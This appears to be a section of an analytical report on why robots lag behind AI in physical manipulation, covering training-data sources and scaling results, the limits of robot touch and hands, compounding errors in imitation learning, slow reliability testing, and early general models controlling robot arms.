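Teleoperation produces the data that best fit a robot, because they record movements its own body made. A December 2026 Economist article, republished by Hindustan Times as *Humanoid robots are coming—sooner than you think*, describes a "data factory" that the Chinese company AgiBot opened in 2024. People there steer robots through tasks in 3,000 square metres of purpose-built rooms, including a mock convenience store. Every hour of data takes an hour of a person's time and an hour of a robot's, and only a fraction of the recordings are useful, according to Construction Physics. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes them clumsy. TechSpot's *AI has read everything on the internet* describes "arm farms" in Eastern Europe, from which operators steer robots elsewhere. Remote work can lower the wage bill, but each hour of data still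 takes at least an hour of work. The largest open dataset of robots performing tasks, ABC-130K, contains only 3,500 hours, according to Understanding AI's *Robot startups are trying everything they can think of*.

Simulation removes that limit, since a computer can run thousands of virtual robots at once. The company Figure taught its humanoid to walk this way and said it obtained years of experience in a few hours. Another company, Skild, trained a four-legged robot's controller for the equivalent of 1,000 years, and the controller kept working after engineers sawed the robot's legs in half. Goldberg agrees that simulated data work well for robots that walk or fly. The data shortage is therefore much less of a problem for robots that mostly move from place to place, which weakens premise 2 for any kind of force that doesn't need hands.

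Handling objects is harder to simulate. Grip depends on friction between surfaces with microscopic bumps and on tiny changes in shape. Goldberg notes that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. The resulting loss of performance when a policy trained in simulation runs on a real machine is called the *sim-to-real gap*.

A robot learning by trial and error also needs an occasional success, and one moving at random will almost never hammer in a nail. Understanding AI describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to do this. Rewarding only the finished job failed. When they added points for steps such as touching and lifting the hammer, the robot learned in 50 hours of training but held the hammer awkwardly. With 25 human demonstrations, it needed only about six hours and had better technique.

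Developers try to narrow the sim-to-real gap by randomly varying the simulated conditions, as DoorMan's makers did with doors, so that the real world looks like one more variation. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained a policy on 5,704 hours of simulated work in 94,200 environments, and the policy could then put a real apple on a real plate. The researchers did not attempt tasks that involved cloth, rope, food or fitting one part into another, and called such tasks an open challenge. Doors and apples are easier to simulate than cloth because they hold their shape.

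Even when a simulation's physics is accurate, a robot trained in it can fail when it meets something the simulation left out. Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of robotics, calls this the "blind gymnast" problem. The robot may perform a routine beautifully after millions of rehearsals, but like a blindfolded gymnast, it crashes when a kerb or a small child gets in the way. Programmers can add obstacles to the simulation, but only the ones they think of.

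Video of real people contains many of the situations that programmers forget. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he doubts that software can recover finger movements from two-dimensional video precisely enough to train robots. Companies therefore pay people to record themselves with better equipment. Rzeczpospolita's *Humanoidy uczą się życia*, relaying reports from MIT Technology Review and the South China Morning Post, describes thousands of casual workers in more than 50 countries who film themselves doing chores for about $15 an hour. One buyer, Scale AI, has gathered 100,000 hours of recordings. Jacobs writes that workers at Objectways in the Indian city of Karur fold towels with cameras on their foreheads and often throw away hundreds of recordings because of a missed step.

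The best evidence that such recordings help comes from Nvidia's *EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a vision-language-action model on 20,854 hours of first-person video. Software estimated the position of each wrist and 21 points on each hand, then converted these into joint angles for a robot hand. The researchers then added about 50 hours of recordings of people and 4 hours of robots doing similar tabletop tasks, so that the model could connect human movements to the robot's cameras and controls. Finally, they gave it up to 100 robot demonstrations of each test task, such as unscrewing a bottle cap or drawing liquid into a syringe. Pretraining on human video raised average task completion by more than 55% compared with training from scratch. The human recordings reduced the amount of robot data needed, but the model still required a few hours of it plus demonstrations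 of each task.

At $15 an hour, 876 million hours of such video would cost about $13 billion, not including equipment, labelling or rejected recordings. Humanoid start-ups raised nearly $12 billion in venture capital in the first eleven months of 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*). A large company or a government could therefore pay to close the gap in hours, but no one knows whether human video can replace most robot data.

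A *world model* learns from recordings to predict what a scene will look like next, often in response to a particular action. It can serve as a simulator that nobody had to program by hand. Waymo and the British company Wayve already use world models to expose self-driving systems to strange situations. But world models predict poorly in situations unlike those in their own training data, so people still have to record enough of those situations. For example, a model trained without recordings of wet cardboard may show a robot lifting a soggy box without the bottom falling out.

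World models can also make incomplete data useful. AgiBot's *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) first predicts how the scene should look a moment later, then uses a separate network to work out which movement would produce that change. AgiBot trained the predicting part on 39,000 hours of video with instructions, some of it without motor commands. It trained the movement part on 32,000 hours of robot recordings, including failures and recordings without instructions. It then trained the parts together on up to 30,000 hours of complete demonstrations.

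Robots that already do paid work could eventually provide more data than any of these methods. Ambi's parcel sorters collected 22 years of data in four years, and Goldberg reports that they still drop a package a few times an hour. Deepak Pathak, Skild's chief executive, told Understanding AI that robots need data to become useful, but customers won't let them collect it until they are useful. Remote operators can help in the meantime. Tau Robotics charges customers in San Francisco $60 an hour to have a humanoid clean their homes, and the work produces training data even if the robot couldn't have done it alone.

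Working robots also tend to repeat the same tasks. A robot that sorts parcels for 22 years collects a lot of data about parcels but none about beds. Studies of robot learning mostly suggest that varied data are more useful than repetitive data. Andrei Danescu, whose company Dexory sells data from its warehouse robots, told Lichtenberg that useful data are repetitive and boring, which may be true for tracking how a warehouse changes.

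### Would 10,000 robots outpace YouTube?

The Economist reports that an unnamed Californian robotics boss estimates a fleet of 10,000 robots could gather training data much faster than YouTube adds content. The article gives no upload rate, so the claim needs checking.

Ten thousand robots working 20 hours a day record 73 million hours, or about 8,300 years, of work in a year. YouTube has long publicised an upload rate of around 500 hours of video a minute, or 263 million hours (30,000 years) a year. The fleet would record 28% as much as that, and matching it would take 36,000 robots. But if Goldberg's total of 35,000 years of video built up over two decades, YouTube grew by an average of 1,750 years of video annually, and the fleet would record almost five times as much. The two YouTube figures are hard to reconcile, since uploads at the publicised rate would reach Goldberg's total in 14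 months.

The boss might still be right about *useful* data. Robots record their own movements, and most YouTube videos do not show hands at work. Even at the higher upload rate, the fleet would produce more useful hours than YouTube if fewer than 28% of uploaded hours were useful for training robots. It would be harder to give 10,000 robots sufficiently varied work.

### What more data achieves

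Developers' datasets have grown a great deal since Goldberg wrote. The largest belongs to Generalist AI, which reported 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* and claimed half a million by the time it announced *GEN-1* in April 2026. Those hours come from "data hands", pincers that people wear while they work, according to *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*.

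| Dataset | Hours | Years | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC-130K | 3,500 | 0.4 | Robots performing tasks, open to anyone |
| EgoScale | 20,854 | 2.4 | First-person video of people using their hands |
| GE-Act 2.0, final stage | 30,000 | 3.4 | Complete demonstrations, over half from one robot model |
| Scale AI | 100,000 | 11 | Recordings of people doing chores |
| Ambi Robotics | about 193,000 | 22 | Robots sorting parcels |
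| Generalist AI | 500,000 | 57 | People working with wearable pincers |
| Goldberg's comparison | 876 million | 100,000 | Text and images for a vision-language model |

Generalist's dataset is more than 50 times the size of the one Goldberg called the largest, but it would have to grow another 1,750-fold to match the text and images in his comparison. Its recordings last nearly twice as long as a 30-year-old has been alive, yet the company says that its GEN-1 model does not solve all tasks. Either wearable pincers capture much less than a person senses, or the model learns much less efficiently than a brain, as Erdil's theory would predict. More hours of recordings may help in both cases, but better recordings or learning methods could help more.

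Researchers describe the benefit of extra data with *scaling laws*, equations that relate a model's performance to the amount of data, computation or model size. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) fitted a power law in which each doubling of the number of training environments or objects removes the same fraction of a policy's remaining shortfall from a perfect score. Performance in new settings followed this pattern for both environments and objects, though each curve had only six data points. Extra demonstrations in the same environments with the same objects showed no clear pattern. A survey of such work in *Teach and Grow* (2026) likewise concludes that variety is often worth more than repetition. This may be why Asimov, a start-up that records its cleaners at work, gives customers the first three-hour clean for free but charges for later visits.

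So far, robot models have kept improving as their datasets grow. In *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026), success rates on 25 tasks kept rising as robot data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. Zheng and colleagues found that error in predicting human hand movements fell steadily with each doubling of the amount of video, up to 20,000 hours, and that models with lower error also did better on a real robot. *UniWAM* (2026), which mixed equal amounts of human and robot data, suggests that human recordings hurt performance when datasets are small but may help when they are large.

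*GE-Act 2.0* provides the most demanding test. AgiBot tried its models on 100 real tasks, such as wiping, pouring and stacking, ten times each. The rooms, lighting and individual objects were all new, and the robot got no practice at the tasks beforehand. Success on AgiBot's main robot rose as follows:

| Hours of complete demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% |
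| 5,000 | 27.3% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% |

The amount of data needed to reach 90% success depends almost entirely on how one extrapolates. From 5,000 to 30,000 hours, success rose by about 22 percentage points per tenfold increase in data. At that rate, reaching 90% would take about 4 million hours, which 10,000 robots could collect in 20 days. But if the failure rate instead follows a power law fitted to the same two results, it would take about 3.7 billion hours, more than four times Goldberg's gap. Both calculations are crude, partly because AgiBot did not give each model the same amount of computation. They differ by a factor of nearly a thousand, so a chart like this can't reliably show when robots will become capable.

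Success rates also varied widely between skills and were closely linked to how much training data covered each one. Robots failed all 240 attempts to work a zip, a skill covered by just 16.4 hours of the data. Working a zip also requires a firm pinch on a small slider and a steady pull while the other arm holds the item, so the shortage of data may not fully explain the failures.

Tasks that require precision need even more data. *The Curse of Precision* (2026) studied three tasks, including fitting a peg into a hole, and found that the number of demonstrations *N* needed for a given success rate followed log *N* = *a* + *b*/(*P* − *c*), where *P* is the error the task permits and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants fitted to the results. As *P* approaches the limit *c*, the number of demonstrations needed rises without bound. If a task that permits an error 1 mm above the limit needs 100 times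 as many demonstrations as a very forgiving task, one that permits an error only 0.5 mm above it would need 10,000 times as many. Unlocking a door may therefore take far more demonstrations than carrying a box.

### Moving to a different body

Robot training data is harder to reuse than text because a recorded movement is specific to the robot it was recorded on. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (Domae, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) surveys what carries over from one robot body to another. Plans and object recognition carry over well, but engineers must still connect the model's output to the new robot's controls, calibrate its movements, and get it to grip with the right force and recover from mistakes. For example, the instruction "lift the cup" can stay the same, but the grasp changes with the number of fingers. None of the 21 methods or groups of methods the paper classifies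 focuses mainly on making a robot stop safely and recover.

*GE-Act 2.0* gives an idea of the penalty. AgiBot's other test robot supplied less than 2% of the final training data, and with the full dataset it succeeded in 31.1% of attempts, against 44.1% for the main robot. With the smallest dataset it had succeeded in only 13.4%, so it gained a good deal from data that came mostly from other machines. Hardware also affected the results, as the main robot dropped more cups when shaking them because its gripper was narrower.

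Training on many bodies at once may reduce the penalty. Ai, Dai and colleagues trained one policy on about 1,000 simulated humanoid, four-legged and six-legged robots, then ran it on real robots without further training. When Zheng and colleagues switched from a hand with 22 joints to a three-fingered one, training on human video still raised success by more than 30 percentage points on both tasks they tried. For premise 3, this means a software improvement can spread to every existing robot at once only if the robots are alike or developers have already adapted the software to the different bodies. A buyer who orders thousands of identical machines mostly has to adapt the software only once.

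### Whether data will be enough

In May 2025 the field's largest research conference closed in Atlanta with a debate on whether "data will solve robotics and automation". Six leading roboticists took part, according to MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*. Amato, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) published a version of the debate, *Data will solve robotics and automation*, in Science Robotics on the same day as Goldberg's editorial.

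Those who favour the data approach point to the history of AI. The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) that methods which learn from data have repeatedly overtaken careful human analysis. This happened in speech recognition and computer vision, and the robot results above fit the pattern so far. The company Generalist AI goes further, claiming that robotics is "no longer limited by data", but it sells the models behind the claim and its main evidence is falling prediction error. In It Can Think's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, a roboticist who leans towards the data side raises the more basic question of what it would mean to "solve" robotics.

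Supporters of classical engineering reply that people already know a lot of the relevant physics. Arriaga and colleagues think it wasteful to run a physics simulator millions of times so that a neural network can learn an approximation of the equations inside it. Engineers can instead calculate which joint angles will put a robot's hand in the right place. They can also test and repair each part of such a system separately, and sometimes guarantee how it will behave. But these methods work best in orderly places. Psiris and colleagues note that classical methods adapt poorly and often need reprogramming when conditions change.

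Goldberg accepts that data-driven methods will eventually win, but proposes using classical engineering to make robots reliable enough to sell, so that they can collect data as they work. He says that Ambi succeeded this way and that he has heard the same about Waymo. The disagreement is therefore more about timing and reliability than about whether learning works. Goldberg told The Robot Report that humanoids able to perform surgery or act as butlers would not arrive in two, five or even ten years.

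Part of his case has since weakened because it relied on the 2025 rate of data collection. General models may also reduce the amount of robot data needed. The Economist reports that OpenAI's Astra, a language model not designed for physical work, can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when given a robotic arm and video from the robot's point of view. But 30,000 hours of demonstrations gave AgiBot's robot a success rate of only 44% on short tasks in new settings, and Ambi's machines still need human help after four years of sorting parcels. The shortage of data is a good explanation for the present lag in manipulation, but companies can buy much of the missing data, so the shortage gives little reason to assume that the lag will last for decades.

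## Why bodies, touch and reliability improve slowly

Most of the robot data that companies can buy records what a camera sees and where the joints or fingers are, but rarely what a hand feels. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that no amount of such data will make robots dexterous. Brooks has built humanoids since 1992, first at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and then at a company that sold thousands of them. He also has a commercial interest in the question, because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has faced doubts from investors who expect humanoids to take over.

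### Brooks's argument about touch

Companies that train robots on video hope to repeat the success of speech recognition, image labelling and language models. Brooks points out that engineers first put the signals for those earlier systems into a form that suited learning, though people often describe the systems as learning from raw data.

A typical speech system measures the sound about 16,000 times a second, boosts the high frequencies that distinguish consonants, cuts the sound into overlapping slices of 25 milliseconds, and splits each slice into frequency bands. Much of this comes from telephone engineers, who needed to know how far they could compress a voice before listeners stopped understanding it, and who showed that the compressed signal still held everything a listener needs.

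Models get similar help with images and text. Software arranges a camera's stream of numbers in a grid that keeps neighbouring points together. A convolutional network, the design behind the 2012 breakthrough in computer vision, then applies the same pattern detectors across the whole grid, so it can recognise a cat in any corner. Software also splits text into tokens from a vocabulary of about 50,000. GPT-3 turned each token into a list of 12,288 numbers that reflects how people use it.

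Brooks argues that nobody can record everything a hand feels while buttoning a shirt and play it back to someone far away, as people can with a voice, a scene or a sentence. Developers therefore don't know which measurements of touch would be enough.

The human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some detect the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Other sensors, in the muscles and tendons, measure stretch and force. To show how much touch matters, Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips numbed, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long, although she can still see the match and feel with the rest of her hand.

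Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. A robot policy responds only to what the robot senses now, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He offers less evidence for this argument and presents it as a research question.

### How far robots can get without touch

One reply to Brooks is that modern neural networks find useful features themselves. Brooks partly concedes this, since speech recognition improved when engineers removed their explicit models of speech sounds. Some later speech models learn directly from the sound wave, and many later image models have replaced convolution with a more general design. A network might therefore learn to process touch without an engineer working out how. That answers Brooks's point about processing but not his point about recording, because a network can only find patterns in a signal that somebody has captured.

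Another reply is that robots may not need much touch. A reader commenting on Brooks's essay recalled that sceptics once thought machines could never master language without experiencing what words describe. Three months after the essay appeared, Physical Intelligence's robots turned a key and spread peanut butter using cameras alone. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that her team was surprised how far robots could get by learning to move between positions "without any other sensing". But she thinks even an internet-sized collection of such data would probably leave more work to do, and notes that people feel resistance when they open a bottle.

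Readers also pointed Brooks to Kim Stenger, a law clerk born without a sense of touch. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He said that nobody without touch can pull the right object out of a bag they can't see into. This claim is narrower than the title of his essay and easier to defend. A police robot might take a laptop from a desk by sight, but it would struggle to search a suspect's pockets.

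Force control is a middle option between cameras and full artificial skin. For more than 40 years, engineers have been able to program a robot arm to behave as if it had a spring and a shock absorber attached. When writing on a whiteboard, for example, the arm acts like a soft spring in the direction of the board, so the pen doesn't break, and like a stiff spring along the surface, so the pen doesn't wander. This takes detailed knowledge of the robot and the task, so it suits factories better than homes.

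Newer motors make force easier to measure. Sangbae Kim of MIT developed electric motors that give way when struck and whose current closely reflects the force they exert. But most learned policies still control positions and affect force only indirectly. Scott Kuindersma, formerly of the humanoid maker Boston Dynamics, told Quanta Magazine that videos and human demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot needs to control force intelligently. He doesn't think every useful task requires force control, but he sees no prospect of a useful autonomous humanoid that controls only positions.

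Robots can avoid some force errors by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal, also of MIT, compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do precisely by inching forward. This helps explain why Boston Dynamics' Atlas moves acrobatically in open space but very slowly when it grasps car parts.

Researchers have begun to collect the missing data. Agrawal's group built a device that holds a robot hand about ten centimetres from the operator's own, and the two move together. Sensors on the robot's fingers and palm record contact while the operator feels forces at the joints. Brooks calls this a step beyond visual data but a long way from capturing everything a person feels. He is probably right that cameras won't be enough for all manual work. But his evidence doesn't show that a robot needs close to 17,000 sensors, because a person who suddenly loses touch has had no time to learn another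 method.

### Whether robot hands match human hands

Reports seem to disagree about how close robot hands come to human ones. In 2026 the Norwegian company 1X unveiled a hand with 25 joints. Its founder claims that it matches or surpasses human capability "across every dimension that matters", according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. It Can Think's *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* describes the newest hands, such as the Sharpa Wave, as nearly matching human ones. But Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human* reports that no robot hand comes close to a human hand's sophistication, reliability and simplicity.

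Favourable reports on robot hands mostly describe particular abilities, while unfavourable ones mostly describe the lack of a hand that combines them all. The newsletter Second Thoughts notes that some robot hands have as many as 27 degrees of freedom (separate ways the joints can move), about as many as a human hand. None combines this with human strength, sensitivity and reliability.

The number of joints in a robot hand is a poor guide to its strength. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) describes a hand with 16 degrees of freedom that can form every type of grasp in a standard test. Its fingertips push with an average peak force of only 2.14 newtons, enough to hold up about 220 grams. An adult can press with tens of newtons. The hand could close around a hammer but probably couldn't hold on to it during a blow.

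Touch sensors involve a similar compromise. Some companies have fitted thousands of them into one fingertip, but according to Second Thoughts, no one has made such tiny sensors withstand heavy use. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, also describes a full hand with durable "skin" as an open challenge. The 1X hand, which is newer than some of these assessments, has both touch sensors and force-controlled joints, according to eWeek's *1X Reveals Humanoid Robotic Hands That Can Pour Tea, Zip Jackets* (2026). Independent tests would have to measure its force, sensitivity and working life together to establish that it matches a human hand.

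The qualities conflict because space in a hand is limited. Every joint that moves independently needs its own motor, and motors small enough to fit inside a finger are weak. Designers can put larger motors in the forearm and connect them to the fingers with tendon-like cables, but cables stretch and fray. *DexLink Hand* (2026), which describes a hand that uses rigid links instead, compares existing hands and concludes that it is still difficult to combine dexterity with small size and low cost.

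Brooks writes that jointed fingers have never been robust, strong and long-lasting enough for real use in factories. The usual robot hand is still either a pair of parallel jaws, a design from the 1960s, or a set of suction cups. Companies have changed their soft packaging so that suction cups can lift it more easily. A robot doesn't always need human-like fingers. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* cites a review of 125 papers that found no benefit from a human-like shape for moving an object within the hand, although other researchers dispute this. The shortcomings of robot hands matter most where the robot's owner can't redesign the task, as in a stranger's house.

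### Weight, falls and wear

The rest of the body involves similar compromises. A bigger battery stores more energy, but the motors use more power to carry its weight. Stronger motors drain the battery faster and produce more heat. Second Thoughts reports that two-legged humanoids typically run for a few hours between charges and that a human-sized one gives off about twice as much heat as a person. Owners can work around short battery life by swapping packs or using wheels, which support the robot's weight without using power but can't climb stairs. Overheating is harder to avoid during continuous work.

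Larger robots are much more dangerous when they fall. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions and materials, has eight times the mass. Brooks calculates that its motors must put in eight times as much energy to keep it balanced, and in a fall the legs can release that energy into anyone nearby. The energy of the drop itself rises 16-fold, because eight times the mass falls twice as far. Feeling safe beside a half-sized humanoid is therefore little reason to feel safe beside a full-sized one. Brooks advises staying three metres away from any full-sized humanoid that is walking.

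Factories can fence robots off from people, but a care or household robot has to work within reach of them. Safety holds back only the owners who care about it, which could matter a great deal for army or police robots.

Wear adds up quickly in a machine that works long hours. A robot hand that closes once every ten seconds for 20 hours a day closes 7,200 times a day and 2.6 million times a year. Unlike skin, a robot's cables and sensors don't repair themselves between shifts. A control policy trained on a new hand may also perform worse once the cables have stretched.

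Robots are also limited by how little time they have to compute a response. A language model can take minutes to answer a question without harm, but a robot carrying a tray has to respond while the tray is tipping. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose policy computed a new set of movements every half second. A glass that falls off a kitchen worktop hits the floor in less time than that. Larger models usually respond more slowly, and faster chips drain the battery and heat the robot unless they are in an outside computer, as DoorMan's were. A self-driving car can brake when its software is uncertain, but a walking robot that freezes in mid-step may fall over.

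Some of these limits don't prevent progress. Kim's motors have become cheaper and more widely available over the past decade, and It Can Think describes a new robot hand that costs $600. But shrinking can't improve bodies as much as it improved chips. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Brooks's estimate that today's robots are perhaps four times as large as they need to be to move the objects people move, so shrinking them might eventually cut their price to a quarter. At the rate Forethought gives for AI chips, the price of computing power falls to a quarter in about four years and then keeps falling.

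Roboticists disagree about how much hardware limits today's robots. Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine that current hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person operates it remotely, and that people who blame it are making excuses. That may go too far, since in the DoorMan tests even experts steering the humanoid sometimes failed to get it through a door.

### Why long tasks fail

A robot that rarely fails at any single step can still fail at most long tasks. If a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and one failure ruins the task, the chance of finishing is *p*^*n*. Over 100 steps, a 99% success rate per step gives a 37% chance of finishing, and a 99.9% rate gives a 90% chance. To finish a 1,000-step task 90% of the time, the robot would need to succeed at about 99.99% of its steps. Making a task ten times as long therefore requires a failure rate about ten times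 lower to keep the same chance of finishing.

This calculation assumes that the steps fail independently and that the robot never retries one. If the robot notices each failure and can retry the step once with the same odds, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens once in 10,000 steps. Its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%, though each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

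Robots that learn from demonstrations may instead do worse than the simple formula implies, because one mistake makes the next more likely. In the standard analysis, a policy chooses wrongly with probability *ε* in the situations that the demonstrator met. If mistakes did not make later ones more likely, the policy would make about *εT* mistakes over *T* movements. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that allows as many as *εT*² mistakes.

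Skilled demonstrators rarely show a robot what to do after an error, so if it knocks a shirt off its hanger, its cameras show a scene unlike anything in its training data. Its next movement is then more likely to be wrong, which makes the scene even less like the training data.

In the worst case, the robot never recovers, so a first mistake at step *t* also spoils the remaining *T* − *t* movements. Adding up the expected mistakes over every step at which the first one could occur gives a total of about *εT*²/2. With one mistake per 1,000 movements, a robot that always recovered would make an average of 0.1 mistakes in a 100-movement task, while one that never recovered would make about five. If the task were twice as long, the averages would be 0.2 and about 19.

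*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner attempts the task, an expert gives the correct action for each situation it reaches, and the developer adds these corrections to the training data and retrains the policy. After enough rounds, the data cover the learner's own mistakes. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task, provided the expert could recover from them within a few steps. The researchers tested DAgger on a kart-racing video game and Super Mario Bros. It can't help with every task, because some mistakes, such as dropping an egg, can't be undone. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, access to an expert brings no improvement over plain imitation.

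Errors can compound faster in robots than in language models. A language model can match a person's choice exactly because it picks from a fixed list of tokens. A joint angle can take any value, so a robot's copy of a movement is always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the resulting error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the physical system would settle down by itself after a disturbance. When the choices are discrete, as in text, the error grows at most polynomially, as in Ross and Bagnell's result, where it grows with the square of the number of steps.

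The exponential result applies to simple policies, whose movements vary smoothly with what the robot senses and involve little or no randomness. Simchowitz and colleagues found that common robotics techniques can avoid it. In their simulated test, a policy that generated movements from noise, as flow matching does, made smaller errors than simple imitation. Its errors were smaller still when it carried out four or eight movements before checking its sensors again. More varied demonstrations also help.

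A robot that acts for longer without checking reacts later to surprises, so developers have to compromise on how often it checks. More data may reduce the need for this compromise. In simulated tests, *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) found that compounding errors played a significant role only with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations. With that dataset, even a policy trained on demonstrations from an expert who reacted only to the current situation did best when it made four movements between checks.

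Hu and colleagues tested corrective data on real robots. In one task, the robot had to take a hanger off a rack, pass it to its other gripper, insert it into both sides of a shirt's collar and hang the shirt up. A person watched and took over when the robot was about to fail. The person first moved the robot back to a position from its earlier training data, then completed that part of the task and ended the attempt. From these corrections, the policy learned to back out and try again.

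With five hours of data, this policy hung the shirt in 78.3% of attempts. An earlier system needed 5,345 demonstrations, or about 89 hours, to reach 75% on a similar task. The comparison is rough because the setups differed, but on their own robot, Hu and colleagues needed at most half as much data as with ordinary demonstrations. Policies that made more recovery attempts tended to succeed more often, although their successful runs took longer in a simulated assembly task.

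Robot datasets usually contain few examples of robots recovering from mistakes. Hu and colleagues examined a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used dataset, and found recovery behaviour in only 3.68% of the recordings. This part of the lag could shrink quickly, because developers can collect such examples without inventing a better robot hand. More examples would help least with tasks where the first mistake breaks something or injures someone.

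### Why each experiment is slow

Testing whether a change has made a robot more reliable takes much longer than testing software. Hu and colleagues evaluated each policy with 60 attempts at each real task. At a success rate of 78.3%, the margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points, too wide to show that their policy was more reliable than the earlier one at 75%. They compared it with a larger set of ordinary demonstrations on only one of the three real tasks, because collecting enough demonstrations for all three would have cost too much.

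Confirming high reliability takes far more attempts. To be 95% confident that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 successes in a row. If each attempt takes two minutes, including the time a person needs to score it and put the shirt back, the test takes 100 hours. Testing ten versions of the policy would take one robot and its attendant 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

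A programmer can run 3,000 one-second software tests on 100 computers in 30 seconds, which is 12,000 times faster than the robot test. Each software test can also start from the same state. In a robot laboratory, the shirt lands differently each time, the light changes during the day, and the gripper wears down over the course of the test.

Robots can also break during an experiment. Kim told Quanta Magazine that people had tried trial-and-error learning on robots with conventional motors, but the machines broke whenever they made a mistake or hit an obstacle. His more flexible motors made such learning practical for walking. Robots can practice quickly and harmlessly in simulation, but because of the sim-to-real gap, someone still has to repeat the important tests on a real machine.

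Learned policies need especially thorough testing because they may act differently in the same situation. At a robotics conference in Boston in May 2026, John Black of Brain Corp, which makes software for cleaning robots, said such systems are "nowhere close" to the required safety levels. According to NDTV, his reasons were that they are unpredictable and that even their makers can't fully see why they act as they do. Black's company sells robots that stick to specific tasks, so he has a reason to stress the weaknesses of general ones.

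Money can speed up testing, since 100 robots can make 3,000 attempts in an hour if the laboratory has enough people to reset them. Developers can also learn about reliability from robots already at work. A parcel sorter makes hundreds of picks an hour, so its developers can soon tell whether an update has reduced the number of dropped packages, and a dropped package usually does little harm. A robot that lifts patients out of bed makes far fewer attempts in a day, and its developers can't let it drop people to measure its failure rate.

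## How long the lag could last

The lag will end at different times for different jobs, because developers can prove a parcel sorter reliable long before they can prove the same of a robot that lifts patients. Predicting when the lag will end for a single job requires estimating both when robots will be skilled enough to do that job and when there will be enough of them to matter. If someone released perfect control software tomorrow, there would be few humanoids to run it. A government that bought a million humanoids today would lack the software for most jobs that involve handling objects, so it would need about a million people at a time to steer them.

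### Why skill could catch up fast

Robot policies with broad training have begun to outperform policies trained for one task. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 policies on 42 simulated tasks, and ten of them on 18 tasks with real two-armed robots. In simulation, the best pretrained policy succeeded in 8.8% of attempts, while the two policies that learned each task separately succeeded in under 1%. Broad training does not guarantee better results, since eight other pretrained policies did worse than both single-task ones. But successive models have improved quickly. On real robots, Physical Intelligence's π0, from 2024, succeeded in 3 of 180 attempts, and its 2025 successor, π0.5, succeeded in 23.

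People steering the same real robots succeeded every time, so the hardware was good enough for these tasks and the failures came from the software. The comparison makes the hardware look somewhat better than it is, because the operators each had more than 1,500 hours of practice and had helped record the training data. Even so, it supports Cotra's view that robots mainly lack good control.

Better robot control might come from a general AI model that was not built for robots. In 2022, Google's SayCan system used a language model to divide chores into steps, such as getting a rag and going to the spill, but other software had to make the movements. In July 2026, *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie et al., 2026) reported that the best general model completed only 5.5% of simulated kitchen tasks when it moved a robot arm directly. A specialised model, MolmoAct, has scored 86% on the benchmark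 from which Anthropic adapted those tasks.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The following week Thijs Simonian, who works on robotics at OpenAI, gave it a robot arm, some brushes and a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that it produced a good painting after five rounds. The arm cost about $150, according to *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Astra planned where to put the brush, checked the result through a camera and chose the next position. Conventional software then calculated the joint angles.

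A painting is weak evidence, because a slightly misplaced brushstroke does little harm and the demonstrator worked for the company. Robocurve, a start-up that tests AI models on real robots, provides better evidence. In its tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 put a block in a bowl in 5% of attempts, while Astra did so in 19 of 20. With only 20 attempts, Astra's true success rate could be as low as about 75%, but the improvement is far too large to be luck. Astra fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20 attempts. It briefly ranked first in RoboDojo, ahead of π0.5.

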